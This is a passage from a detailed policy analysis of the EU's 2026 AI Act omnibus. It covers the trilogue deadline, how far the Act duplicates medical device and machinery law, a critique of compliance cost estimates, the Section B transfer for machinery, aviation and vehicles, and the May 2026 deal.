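The negotiators also had time to recover from one failed session. Before the trilogues began, the presidency had aimed for an agreed text in May, according to Inside Privacy, so on 29 April it was not yet behind schedule. But a deal had to come well before the deadline, because formal adoption would take weeks. The deal of 7 May took 81 days to enter into force. At that pace, a deal after about 13 May would have missed the deadline, although the institutions could probably have moved faster. The two-week pause that the Greens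 described would have ended on 12 or 13 May.

The case that negotiators used the deadline as pressure rests on incentives and dates. None of them admitted to it, and people who do this rarely would. Kokalari spoke of finishing "in time for the high-risk rules", which shows only awareness of the deadline. After the May agreement, Kokalari said in the EPP Group's statement that its biggest priority had been to give companies more time and cut red tape. The extra time had already been on offer in April, so the EPP was prepared to risk it for something more.

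Legislators could have adopted the postponement separately, as DIGITALEUROPE had proposed in February. That would have protected companies from the deadline, but it would also have removed the main reason for either side to compromise on the product laws.

### What would have happened on 2 August

Without a new law, the AI Act's original timetable would have stood. Of the high-risk duties, only those for Annex III uses would have begun on 2 August 2026, as the dates in Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement* confirm. Some reports gave the impression that all of them would begin then.

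Companies would have faced binding duties without finished standards, rather than the "total legal vacuum" that Van Sparrentak warned of. The European committee writing these standards had indicated that the full set might not be ready before December 2026, according to a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster that longform.social cites.

Some countries might also have had no authority to enforce the rules. Enza Iannopollo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, pointed out that the rules cannot be enforced without one, but added that governments could appoint one quickly and that some had already done so. A company selling in several countries would have had to track which ones were ready, and could have faced fines in one country for a system that nobody was checking in another.

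The other parts of the package would have lapsed or waited too:

- Providers of generative AI already on the market would have had to mark their output from 2 August 2026, without the extra three or six months under discussion.
- Member states would have had to open their regulatory sandboxes by the same date.
- The new ban on nudification tools would not have existed, although both institutions wanted it.
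- The AI Office would not have gained the new supervisory powers in the omnibus.

Legislators could still have adopted the omnibus after August. The duties would then have applied for some weeks or months before being suspended until December 2027, which would have been awkward for a company that had just paid to comply. Belitz advised companies not to count on a delay. He wrote that those that had paused their preparations in late 2025 should restart at once, because a company starting from nothing could no longer realistically be ready by August.

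## How far the two sets of rules duplicate each other, and at what cost

Supporters of the exemption argued that the AI Act mostly repeats what product law already requires, while opponents argued that it mostly adds new requirements. Each side was right about some requirements. The two sets of rules overlap more for medical devices than for machines, and more in the procedures a company must run than in what it has to find out about its AI.

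### Requirement by requirement

The most detailed official comparison covers medical devices. It is a set of answers to manufacturers' questions, published jointly in June 2025 by the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and Artificial Intelligence Board (MDCG 2025). The answers are not binding and do not represent the Commission's official position, but all the member states have representatives on both bodies.

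The two laws require nearly the same work on several points, including risk management throughout the life of the device, a quality management system, detailed technical documentation and monitoring after sale. A company that already sells medical software legally should have all four. The AI Act widens these requirements. For example, risk management must also cover fundamental rights and biased data, and the quality system must include procedures for data governance, record-keeping and human oversight.

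The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, overlaps less with the AI Act. It covers software, autonomous systems and cybersecurity, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes, but much of it concerns the machine and its production, with little on how the manufacturer developed the AI.

| AI Act duty | Medical Device Regulation | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
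| Risk management (Article 9) | Close match on health and safety | Close match on health and safety |
| Technical file (Article 11) | Close match | Close match |
| Quality system (Article 17) | Close match, except for the AI-specific parts | Partial, mostly about production |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Close match | Weak, mainly a register of complaints |
| Data governance and bias (Article 10) | Partial, through rules on clinical data | No specific rule |
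| Logging (Article 12) | No close match | Partial, for some AI only |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Partial, through safe design and usability | Partial, through stop controls |
| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity (Article 15) | Partial, through clinical evidence and general security | Partial, through rules on reliable controls |

The gap in data governance, which critics of the exemption often cited, is narrower for medical devices than they suggested. To evaluate the finished device, the Medical Device Regulation requires robust clinical data that represent the intended patients. Article 10 of the AI Act also covers the data used to train the system. Under the Regulation, a developer could in principle train a system on a poor collection of images and still pass a clinical study. However, MDCG expects training data to represent the intended patients too, and wants manufacturers to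 identify groups for whom the model performs worse. A company that follows this advice already does much of what Article 10 requires.

Logging is a clearer addition to medical device law, because only the AI Act requires the system to record events automatically while it runs. Medical device law also has rules on "traceability", but they cover tracking each product through the supply chain by a unique identifier. A hospital can use them to find out which product it bought.

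Machinery law comes closer to the AI Act on record-keeping than the critics acknowledged. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation requires control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" to record data on their safety-related decisions, which must remain available for a year. Ståhl and Romani's hypothetical forklift, which fails to brake for a colleague, might therefore have kept a record even without the AI Act. But a model that stops learning before sale may fall outside this rule. The records are also meant to show an authority that the machine complies, so they might not help a driver who is blamed.

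The rules for machinery and medical devices already contain partial equivalents of the AI Act's human oversight requirement. Machines have long had emergency stops, and makers of medical devices must design them so that the intended users can operate them safely. Article 14 of the AI Act also requires that the person in charge be able to understand the system's limits and override its output. MDCG warns that an override can itself be dangerous. For example, a highly autonomous surgical robot should not let someone interrupt a critical step if that would put the patient at risk. This supports the industry's argument that people who know the product have to interpret the general rule, though they can do so under either section of Annex I.

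Medical device law already requires general cybersecurity, and the AI Act adds a requirement to protect against attacks specific to AI. Medical devices are outside the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act, so the complaint about a "triple layer" of regulation is weaker for them if that act is the third layer.

### One diagnostic device under both laws

Suppose a company develops software that examines photographs of moles for signs of skin cancer. Such diagnostic software normally belongs to class IIa or higher under the Medical Device Regulation, so a notified body has to assess it. This assessment requirement makes the software high-risk under the AI Act, but the AI Act does not move it into a higher medical class.

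The company can add what the AI Act requires to its existing quality manual and risk file, so it doesn't need a second set. The risk file already covers missed cancers and false alarms, and the company adds risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination against patients with dark skin. It also adds procedures for managing data and for the other AI duties to the quality manual.

The biggest addition is probably the work on data. Medical device law already requires a clinical evaluation with patients like those who will use the product. The company must now examine its training images for bias, address any it finds, and document all this. It can use results from the clinical evaluation to support its accuracy claims if it fixed the metrics and thresholds in advance, as Article 9 requires. It must also build in automatic logging.

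All of this goes into a single technical file, and the medical device procedure governs the assessment. One notified body can assess compliance with both sets of requirements if it is competent and authorised to assess AI. For devices in classes IIa and IIb, notified bodies check the documentation of representative devices rather than every device, and MDCG confirms that the same sampling rules apply to high-risk AI. A company with several similar diagnostic programs might therefore have only one file examined before it gets its certificate.

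Once the product is on sale, the company can add the AI Act's monitoring to its existing monitoring plan. The two laws also divide up the reporting of serious incidents. Article 73(10) of the AI Act requires makers of medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because the Medical Device Regulation has its own system for reporting injuries and deaths.

Updates are harder, because a company may want to retrain its model every few months. The AI Act lets it describe planned changes in the original assessment, so that they do not require a new one. *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act*, a 2025 report by Al-Faruque, lists predetermined changes among the main subjects of the joint guidance. But the detailed international guidance on planning such changes for medical devices was still being prepared in June 2025.

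The AI Act gives this company more to do, but most of the extra work fits into the files it already keeps and the audits it already undergoes, unless the company has to find a new notified body because its current one cannot assess the AI.

### Why companies doubt the combined procedures

This arrangement is possible because Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) let manufacturers include the AI duties in their existing procedures. MDCG "strongly" encourages manufacturers to use the flexibility in Article 8(2), but adds that they must still comply fully with both laws.

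The provisions help most where product law already has a matching procedure. Article 17(3), for instance, applies to companies whose sector's law requires a quality management system or an equivalent. Every maker of medical devices must have one. Under the Machinery Regulation, only some assessment procedures require a full quality system, so a small machine maker may have to build one largely for the AI Act, which would be a new duty rather than a duplicated one.

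Industry's objections concern the difficulty of merging the two sets of work. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) wrote that manufacturers could not tell how the new AI standards would fit with their product standards, or whether the two would conflict. It also complained that existing assessment bodies lacked clear authority to check the AI Act's duties. A single file covering both sets of rules is of limited use if companies don't know what an assessor will accept in it.

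Interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, reported in *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), give this some support. Even healthcare companies with experience of European and American approval found it difficult to align the AI Act with medical device rules, especially for products that combine image analysis with a language model. One manufacturing firm could document how it had developed its AI but did not know which validation methods would count. However, larger healthcare organisations were using their experience with medical device law to solve such problems, and one healthcare provider expected an easier transition than companies in previously unregulated fields would have.

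Surveys suggest that uncertainty about the AI Act was a more common worry than duplication. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the omnibus proposals, reports 106 replies from a panel of small and medium-sized firms. Asked about difficulties with the Act, 30% named uncertainty about its scope and rules, 18% access to standards, guidance and other tools, and 8% bureaucratic hurdles or duplication with existing procedures. The panel was open to small firms of every kind, so the last figure may understate the problem for makers of regulated products. In the Commission's wider consultations, all groups of respondents were concerned about how the Act interacts with other EU laws.

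These reports also describe preparation for the duties on AI in products, which had not yet started. No company had taken a product through a combined assessment with those duties in force, so industry's claim that the procedures do not work in practice was a forecast, as was the AI Office's claim that they would.

### Where the €31 billion comes from

DIGITALEUROPE's largest figure matches an estimate that predates the AI Act. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, a report for the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, Mueller (2021) calculated that the Commission's draft law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. DIGITALEUROPE cites this report for its own claim about investment.

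Mueller's calculation relied on a study that the research institute CEPS and two partners had prepared for the Commission. In CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), the institute objected that Mueller had misused its work. The study had estimated that compliance could add 17% to the cost of an AI system, and Mueller had apparently applied this to all expected spending on AI. CEPS gave two reasons why that was wrong:

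- The main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total.
- The 17% is for a company that meets none of the requirements already. Most companies would test the accuracy of their AI without a law.

The Commission called CEPS's 17% estimate "flawed", while the think tank stood by it, according to Tech Monitor. CEPS was defending its own study, but it was also well placed to explain what the figure meant.

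Correcting only for the share of AI systems that are high-risk reduces the €31 billion estimate to about €3.1 billion, or some €620 million a year. That is close to the top of the Commission's range of €200 million to €600 million a year, which includes verification. Most of the difference between the two estimates therefore comes from counting AI that the high-risk rules do not cover. Because the estimates share a source, their closeness after this correction does not confirm either.

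The €31 billion figure reappeared in the omnibus debate in the title of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an article by DIGITALEUROPE's director general. The article does not explain the figure and instead gives DIGITALEUROPE's estimate that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year, roughly half the annual rate that €31 billion over five years implies. Both figures cover the whole cost of the law, not only the cost for products with their own safety laws, so they do not show how much a transfer to Section B would save.

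### Where the €600,000 comes from

The estimate for a single small firm comes from interviews by Kilian and colleagues. Bonefeld-Dahl explains it in a footnote as €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff.

In the study, these amounts come from different companies. Legal technology companies reported annual costs of €200,000 to €300,000. One medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000. Some AI providers expected to spend €100,000 a year on compliance staff, in addition to 10 to 20% of their managers' time. Adding these amounts together gives a total that no interviewed company reported, and may count staff twice, since the annual figure for legal technology probably includes some staff costs. The study summarises the cost as €100,000 to €300,000 a year.

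The day before the article appeared, DIGITALEUROPE, CECIMO and dozens of other associations issued a joint industry statement that explains the €600,000 differently. It lists compliance staff, outside certification and management time, with no separate €300,000 for operations.

The sample was also unsuited to measuring duplication. It ranged from firms with five employees to one with about 4,000, and included defence, finance and publishing companies with no Section A product law for the AI Act to duplicate. Much of the spending they reported was expected spending. One of the three authors runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI, and sits on the board of the German AI Association. Another works partly for CertifAI. The association has reason to emphasise the burden on its members, and CertifAI could earn money from their compliance. The interviews still have some value, but 23 conversations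 cannot establish what a "typical" small manufacturer pays.

In March, industry presented the €600,000 figure as the initial cost of complying with the AI Act. On 7 May, after the agreement on machinery, DIGITALEUROPE instead called it "duplicative Year 1 compliance costs" that a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer would no longer have to pay. Its source was the same study, which had not separated duplicate work from new work. The later claim also assumes that no AI requirements will replace the old ones in machinery law.

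Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022) modelled a company with 150 employees, €23.2 million in revenue and an AI research and development budget of about €3.4 million a year. A cost of €600,000 would be less than 3% of that company's revenue but more than a sixth of its AI research and development budget. It would probably be a much heavier burden for a firm with 50 employees, the size in Bonefeld-Dahl's example, and even €200,000 could stop a small project.

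Bonefeld-Dahl describes one manufacturer that did abandon a project. Animals kept triggering a factory's safety light barriers at night and shutting down production, so the manufacturer developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects. It dropped the project after looking at the requirements, which included more documentation, evidence on bias, security testing and monitoring after sale. The loss to the factory was real, but most of this burden was not duplication, because machinery law has no specific rule on biased data. The evidence on bias also mattered for safety, because the machine would keep running if the camera mistook a crouching worker for an animal.

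### The Commission's lower figures

The lower estimate that industry quotes, €319,000, has a better source. The joint industry statement attributes it to the Commission's original impact assessment. Bonefeld-Dahl rounds it up and attributes it to the study behind that assessment. Most of it is probably the cost of a new quality management system, which CEPS put at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance.

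Only a company with no quality system pays this cost in full. A medical device maker must already have one, so its extra cost should be much lower. Commission staff explained in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that the Commission left this item out of its main estimate because most companies that make AI already had such systems. That assumption is reasonable for medical technology, but less so for a young software company or a small workshop.

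Excluding the quality system, the Commission's impact assessment estimated a cost of about €10,000 for a company that follows standard business practice, and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. Most of the gap between that €10,000 and industry's €319,000 therefore depends on what a company is assumed to have in place already.

The European Commission acknowledged in November 2025 that there were "no reliable calculations" of what the AI Act costs businesses, since most of the Act did not yet apply. It still estimated that costs would be 34% higher without harmonised standards, and used that estimate to value the postponement at €68 million to €204 million a year.

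The 34% figure is based on weak evidence. The Commission surveyed companies that had volunteered to prepare early for the AI Act and received 44 replies, not all of which covered every question. On this question, 40% of respondents gave no figure. The average is 34% only if these companies are counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out raises it to about 57%. The published percentages are also consistent with a group of only 15 or 30 respondents. The Commission's figure may well be too low, but a better calculation from so few answers would not be much more reliable.

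| Estimate | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| €31 billion over five years | Mueller | The 2021 draft law, with costs applied to all AI |
| €3.3 billion a year | Bonefeld-Dahl | Compliance with the AI Act across the economy |
| €200 million to €600 million a year | European Commission | High-risk AI, including verification |
| Up to €600,000 at the start | Bonefeld-Dahl | One small firm, with costs from different companies added up |
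| €100,000 to €300,000 a year | Kilian and colleagues | One company, from interviews |
| About €10,000, plus verification | European Commission | One company that already follows standard practice |

None of these estimates isolates the cost of duplication. Measuring it would mean following several manufacturers as they comply with both laws, and recording the hours they spend repeating work separately from the hours they spend on new work, such as checking training data. A transfer might save small firms a substantial amount, but legislators negotiating in April did not know whether the saving was closer to €5,000 or €200,000 per company.

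### Too few assessment bodies

A combined assessment requires a notified body that can judge both the product and the AI. The European Commission reported that companies developing AI named the capacity of these bodies among their main difficulties. Many member states had been late in setting up the authorities that designate notified bodies, so the Commission expected that some companies might have to delay their products or pay to switch to a body in another country.

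This could matter more to the company with the skin cancer software than the extra paperwork. If its usual notified body is not authorised to assess AI, even a perfectly integrated file will not be enough to get the product to patients. Companies that Kilian and colleagues interviewed already feared delays and inconsistent decisions because they had experienced both under the Medical Device Regulation.

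The problem remained in the summer of 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* states in a recital that late standards and delays in setting up national conformity assessment arrangements had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". It gives no count of the assessment bodies that were ready.

### The standards in late 2026

Missing standards make the shortage of assessors worse, because manufacturers that could otherwise have checked their own products need a notified body instead.

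In early 2025, the joint committee of the European standards bodies was working on about 35 projects for the AI Act. Kilian and colleagues list the dates on which it then expected to vote on the main ones:

- bias and the quality of datasets: June 2026
- cybersecurity and quality management: July 2026
- risk management and logging: late September 2026

These were forecasts, and the committee had missed earlier deadlines. Even after a favourable vote, the Commission has to publish a reference to the standard in the Official Journal before companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply.

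EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation were not yet available either. Until they are, machine manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards where these cover the same requirements, but the AI Act's standards were also late.

Part of the difficulty is technical: a standard for lifts can limit the force of a closing door, but no single accuracy figure suits both a robot's camera and software that looks for skin cancer. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes general standards for all AI, completed by profiles for each sector. This would also address part of the complaint about duplication, because a profile could list which of a manufacturer's existing tests already satisfy the AI Act. However, writing the profiles would take staff, and small companies told Kilian and colleagues that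 they rarely had the people to take part in such work.

Bitkom's *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards* asked for 24 more months before the high-risk duties begin and for standards that draw on existing industry practice. Makers of regulated products got 12 months. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, a legal commentary published in September, Raposo (2026) argues that the omnibus did little more than provide extra time.

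The extra year still helps manufacturers. Companies told Kilian and colleagues that they need about 12 months to implement a single standard, even with outside help. Under the old timetable, standards voted on in September 2026 would have left manufacturers less than a year before August 2027. They now have until August 2028, so the Commission would have to publish the references by about August 2027 to give them 12 months. That would be enough only if they can work on several standards at once.

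## What protection changes when a product law moves to Section B

Besides cost, the two sides disagreed about what moving a product law to Section B does. Cyprus expected the move to leave whole sectors "largely exempted" from the high-risk rules, while Parliament expected product law to provide the same protection. Both outcomes are possible because the move ends the AI Act's direct duties and relies on the Commission to write replacements. The Commission's obligation under EU law to write them is much stronger for some products than for others.

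### How the duties stop and how they return

For a manufacturer, the change works like this:

1. The AI stays high-risk in name.
2. Article 2(2) switches off almost everything that normally follows from that classification, including the duties on data, logging and quality management.
3. The Commission adds AI requirements to the detailed rules under the product law.
4. The manufacturer must meet those requirements once the new rules apply, and the product's usual authorities enforce them.

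The second step takes effect even if the third has not happened. If the Commission is late, only the product law applies, with whatever safety requirements it already contains.

The European Union's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act slightly lengthened the list of provisions that still apply to Section B products. Under the new Article 60a, member states may let companies test high-risk AI in these products in real-world conditions before sale. A state that does so must adopt a framework, notify the Commission and require a testing plan agreed with the authority. The old limit on regulatory sandboxes remains, so manufacturers freed from the duties also lose some support. Read literally, Article 2(2) exempts these systems even from the bans in Article 5, although a safety component will seldom do anything they prohibit.

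For cars, the third step depends on weak wording. The clauses that the AI Act added to the two vehicle laws, set out in the European Commission's *Article 107* and *Article 109*, require the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts certain acts on AI safety components. The Commission has no deadline for adopting such an act, and it can consider a requirement and still decide against it. The clauses also cover only Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which leaves out quality management, incident reporting and monitoring after sale.

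Machinery law received a stricter version. The Commission must adopt AI requirements for machinery that reflect those articles and four others, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

Parliament and the Council have limited control over what the Commission writes. Either can object to a delegated act on machinery within two months, or four if it extends the period, but neither can amend the text. Vetoing a weak act would do little to protect workers, because manufacturers would face no new AI requirements until the Commission produced another. Rules on cars often take the form of implementing acts, on which a committee of national experts gives its opinion.

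The high-risk duties for Section A products do not start until 2 August 2028 either, so a machine loses none of those duties by being in Section B before then. A gap in protection opens only if the replacement rules are not in place on that date. The AI Act's obligations had not yet begun when Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, complained that they "no longer apply" to AI safety components in machinery and that the safeguards were stuck in a "regulatory lay-by". They have a stronger case when they ask what the replacement rules will contain, since nobody knows yet.

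### What aviation has produced so far

Aviation and motor vehicles have been in Section B from the start, so they are the best test of whether replacement rules arrive. The test is still at an early stage because the clauses requiring the Commission to take account of the AI Act began to apply only on 27 July 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts the EU's aviation rules, began its work on AI in June 2024, before the AI Act entered into force. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 sets of rules to amend, from aircraft design to air traffic control. Annex I lists the main aviation law only as far as it concerns drones, so EASA's plan extends well beyond the products in Section B.

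The planned dates below come from EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026).

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| EASA starts work | June 2024 |
| First proposal goes out for consultation | November 2025 |
| EASA adopts general AI specifications | Planned for 2027 |
| Commission adopts rules for the fields named in the AI Act | Planned for 2027 |
| Commission adopts rules for other fields, such as aerodromes | Planned for 2028 |

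If the plan holds, the first binding rules will have taken about three years. That is less than the five to ten years the TIC Council's testing companies predicted for a transfer, but more than the negligible delay DIGITALEUROPE expected. The 2027 rules would arrive before the Section A duties start, so keeping aviation in Section A would not have protected passengers any sooner.

The plan may already be behind schedule. EASA had scheduled a second consultation for early 2026, but EASA (2026), a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, lists only the first proposal and new guidance among the agency's recent regulatory work. EASA also had a head start because it had published an AI roadmap in 2023. The Commission has about two years to do something similar for machinery, though it has to amend only one regulation instead of 17 sets of rules.

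The content of EASA's AI work is more encouraging for supporters of Section B than its timetable. EASA presents the November proposal as a response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. The agency's wider framework covers human oversight, transparency and fairness. It also covers how developers selected and labelled their data, because with machine learning "the behaviour of the model cannot be separated from the data". Critics of the transfer feared losing this kind of check. A specialist regulator can evidently keep it, though by September 2026 EASA had listed no adopted AI rules.

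### What vehicle law has produced so far

The EU has updated its vehicle law on driverless cars quickly, but has not brought it closer to the AI Act. In March 2026 the Commission exempted cars that park themselves from the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of fully automated vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) caps the speed at 30 km/h and requires the automated system to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. Testers cover the sensors, cut the wireless connection and place objects behind curves and on ramps. The regulation does not mention the AI Act and adds no rule on training data.

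The Commission breached no duty here, since the clause on taking the AI Act into account did not yet apply. The parking rules still show how vehicle law regulates AI without taking that Act into account. Vehicle law mostly requires tests of what the car does, while the AI Act also covers how the developer built the system. The vehicle rule is stricter in one respect, because avoiding all collisions is a clearer requirement than "an appropriate level of accuracy".

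But several of the tests rely on the manufacturer to specify the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. If a toddler is smaller than the object used, those tests won't reveal the danger unless the approval authority asks for extra ones. A check of the training data might reveal it by showing that the developers had used few pictures of small children.

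Much vehicle law comes from a United Nations forum, which adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

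A separate UN working group is preparing a reference document on AI in vehicles. The draft was unfinished in June 2026, and the group asked the UN forum WP.29 for more time (GlobalAutoRegs, *AI informal group status report to WP.29*). WP.29 gave it another year, until June 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Commission may not be satisfied with the result. In March, its representative questioned whether the group's revised remit would still serve the needs of a number of participating countries (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Revisions on Terms of Reference of IWG on AI*, 2026).

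Carmakers have detailed safety rules for automated driving but no deadline for requirements modelled on the AI Act. Section B has so far exempted them in practice from the AI Act's duties, though not from safety law.

### The forklift that does not brake

In Ståhl and Romani's story, the forklift's automatic brake never engages, but the driver stops by hand just in time. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious only if it causes harm, such as death or serious injury, so the maker would not have had to report this near miss under Section A either. Suppose instead that the driver brakes too late and the colleague is badly hurt.

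Suppose also that the accident happens after 2 August 2028 and that machinery law requires a third party to assess the braking system. Without that requirement, the AI would not be high-risk, and the choice of section would make no difference.

| Question | Section A | Section B, before a new act | Section B, after a new act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the maker check its training data? | Yes | No specific rule | Yes, if the act reflects Article 10 |
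| Must the system keep logs? | Yes | Only if its behaviour is "self-evolving" | Yes, if the act reflects Article 12 |
| Must the maker report the accident as an AI incident? | Yes | No, only general duties on dangerous products | Yes, if the act reflects Article 73 |
| Must the employer keep logs and tell staff about the AI? | Yes | Not under the AI Act | Not among the duties to carry over |
| Does the injured worker have a right to the logs? | No | No | No |

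Under Section A, a useful record would be more likely to exist, but the worker would not automatically receive it. The maker and the employer would each have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The worker could complain to the market surveillance authority, which can demand the maker's documents, or could ask a court to order disclosure under ordinary liability law. The AI Act's right to an explanation covers decisions made with Annex III systems, such as rejecting a job application, so it would not help someone hit by a forklift.

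Logs would also be only a partial answer to the trade unionists' question about whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. They might show that the camera was working but the software did not detect a person. To learn whether poor training data was the cause, someone would have to read the technical file, which the maker must show to authorities but not to accident victims.

If Section B applied without a new act, that evidence might not exist, because the maker would have no specific duty to examine its training data. The record-keeping rule in machinery law would help only if the braking system keeps learning after sale.

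The maker could follow the AI Act's harmonised standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard describes how to meet a legal requirement and cannot create a protection the law does not guarantee.

Once the new act applies, the maker's duties should be close to those under Section A if the Commission transfers them faithfully. The trade unionists want the Commission to finish well before the deadline and to show publicly how it has carried over each safeguard. This is sensible because the law requires the Commission to transfer only the "relevant" requirements, an undefined term that also weakened Parliament's amendment 75.

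The employer's duties are less likely to return. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI in the workplace, and to keep the logs they control. Article 26 is not on the Commission's list for machinery, and machinery law mainly regulates the companies that make and sell machines. Workplace safety law still requires employers to provide safe equipment and warn staff of risks, but it has no matching rule on AI logs. Losing the duty to keep logs could be the most lasting loss for the injured worker, because the employer may be the one holding the forklift's recent data.

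Older models could be exempt from the new duties whether machinery is in Section A or Section B. Under the amended AI Act, a maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the duties begin can keep selling the same design without meeting them. Even if machinery had stayed in Section A, a warehouse could therefore have bought new forklifts without AI logs well after August 2028. Under Section B, whether machinery gets a similar grace period depends on how the Commission writes its act.

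### Rights, fines and accident reports

The AI requirements for machinery will go into an annex of health and safety requirements. Discrimination that injures nobody is hard to cover there, though few safety components in machines could cause it.

Moving a product law to Section B also removes one way to obtain evidence about discrimination. Article 77 lets bodies that enforce fundamental rights obtain AI Act documentation through the market surveillance authority. An equality body investigating the forklift could not use Article 77 once machinery was in Section B. It would need powers under other EU or national law, which the EU expressly left intact.

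Moving a product law to Section B also replaces the AI Act's penalties and enforcement powers with the product law's own. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the main high-risk duties. It also gives authorities access to training data and, under strict conditions, to source code.

How much this matters depends on how the product reaches the market. A carmaker needs official approval before it can sell a new type of car, and refusing approval is a stronger sanction than a later fine. Many machine makers assess their own products, so an inspector may not see a machine until after someone has bought it. The power to demand training data would have been more useful for machines than for cars.

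Critics also worried about the duty to report serious incidents. The Commission must carry that duty over for machinery, but the clauses for cars and aircraft do not cover it. Aviation needs it less because aviation law already has its own system for reporting safety occurrences. For cars, the duty to report a crash caused by AI depends entirely on vehicle law.

### Three vehicles and three timetables

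A company site might have an AI-equipped forklift in the warehouse, a self-parking car outside and a drone that inspects the roof. All three must recognise people and avoid them. The forklift's AI requirements are due by August 2028 and should include quality management and incident reporting. The drone's requirements may arrive in 2027, shaped by EASA, and the car's have no date. A firm that sells person-detection software for all three would have to follow each set of requirements separately as it develops.

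DIGITALEUROPE had cited cars and aircraft as evidence that Section B does not end the common approach to AI. The drafts and plans now differ in content as well as timing, which supports the critics' prediction of fragmentation.

Writing rules sector by sector also leaves more room for oversights. The 2024 Act required the Commission to take AI requirements into account under certain articles of the main aviation law, but omitted others. In 2026, the European Union had to extend this obligation to seven more articles.

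But sectoral rules can bring consistency between countries. A UN official quoted in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) welcomed the driverless vehicle rules for "preventing fragmented national approaches". A carmaker that exports worldwide may care more about having the same rules in Europe and Asia than about sharing them with forklift makers, though the software firm would probably have the opposite preference.

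### What product law and its inspectors still provide

Supporters of the transfer reply, correctly, that product law forbids dangerous products with or without AI. A forklift that fails to stop for people is an unsafe machine under either section, and authorities can order it off the market. EASA takes the same view of aircraft, writing in its September paper that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

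However, a general ban on unsafe products does less to reveal hidden defects than the AI Act's duties on data and testing. Those duties are meant to find a faulty braking system, for example, before it endangers someone behind a stack of boxes.

Supporters also argue that sectoral authorities have more experience, and aviation shows this. EASA proposes to vary its requirements according to how much people rely on an AI tool. The tool may need no separate qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need one if staff act on the output without such a check. Such a practical distinction would be hard to draw for every industry in a general law on AI.

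Such experience has limits in the vehicle sector. According to the proposal to set up the UN's working group on AI in vehicles, manufacturers were already presenting vehicles with AI in safety-critical functions, while approval authorities "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes". The guidance meant to fill that gap is now due in June 2027.

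## The May agreement and what it left for later

Eight days after the failed session of 28 April, the negotiators met again and agreed to move the machinery law to Section B and keep the other eleven product laws in Section A. This was close to option D in the Council of the EU's April note (2026).

### From 29 April to 7 May

The Council began preparing for the next round of talks at once. On 29 April its secretariat drew up a note headed "Preparation for the trilogue" for ambassadors to discuss in Coreper on 6 May. The heading still listed only two laws to amend, the AI Act and the main aviation law, whereas the final regulation also amends the Machinery Regulation. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, wrote in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery amendment was "presented at short notice" and remained contentious for a long time.

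By 30 April Germany's state secretary, Markus Richter, was asking for only the industrial laws to move. On 5 May Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said she was "very confident" of a solution the next day and that the negotiators had to find "a good formulation and a good text", according to Agence Europe. A European source told the same reporter that the transfer was still the main issue. Virkkunen had every reason to sound optimistic, so her remarks are weak evidence that the two sides had begun to argue about drafting rather than principle.

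Both teams were due to settle their positions on 6 May. The ambassadors were to meet in Coreper, while the co-rapporteurs, Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara, met the shadow rapporteurs of all the political groups. Reuters reported in *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) that the talks then lasted nine hours. Table.Media reported that the negotiators emerged with a deal at 4:39 am on 7 May.

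The result is the best evidence of what the ambassadors decided. Cyprus probably could not offer to move any law in April, but on the night of 6 May it agreed to move the machinery law, so the ambassadors had presumably allowed it to. The seven governments that had opposed Parliament's amendment could accept this without contradicting themselves, because they had objected to moving the whole set of laws.

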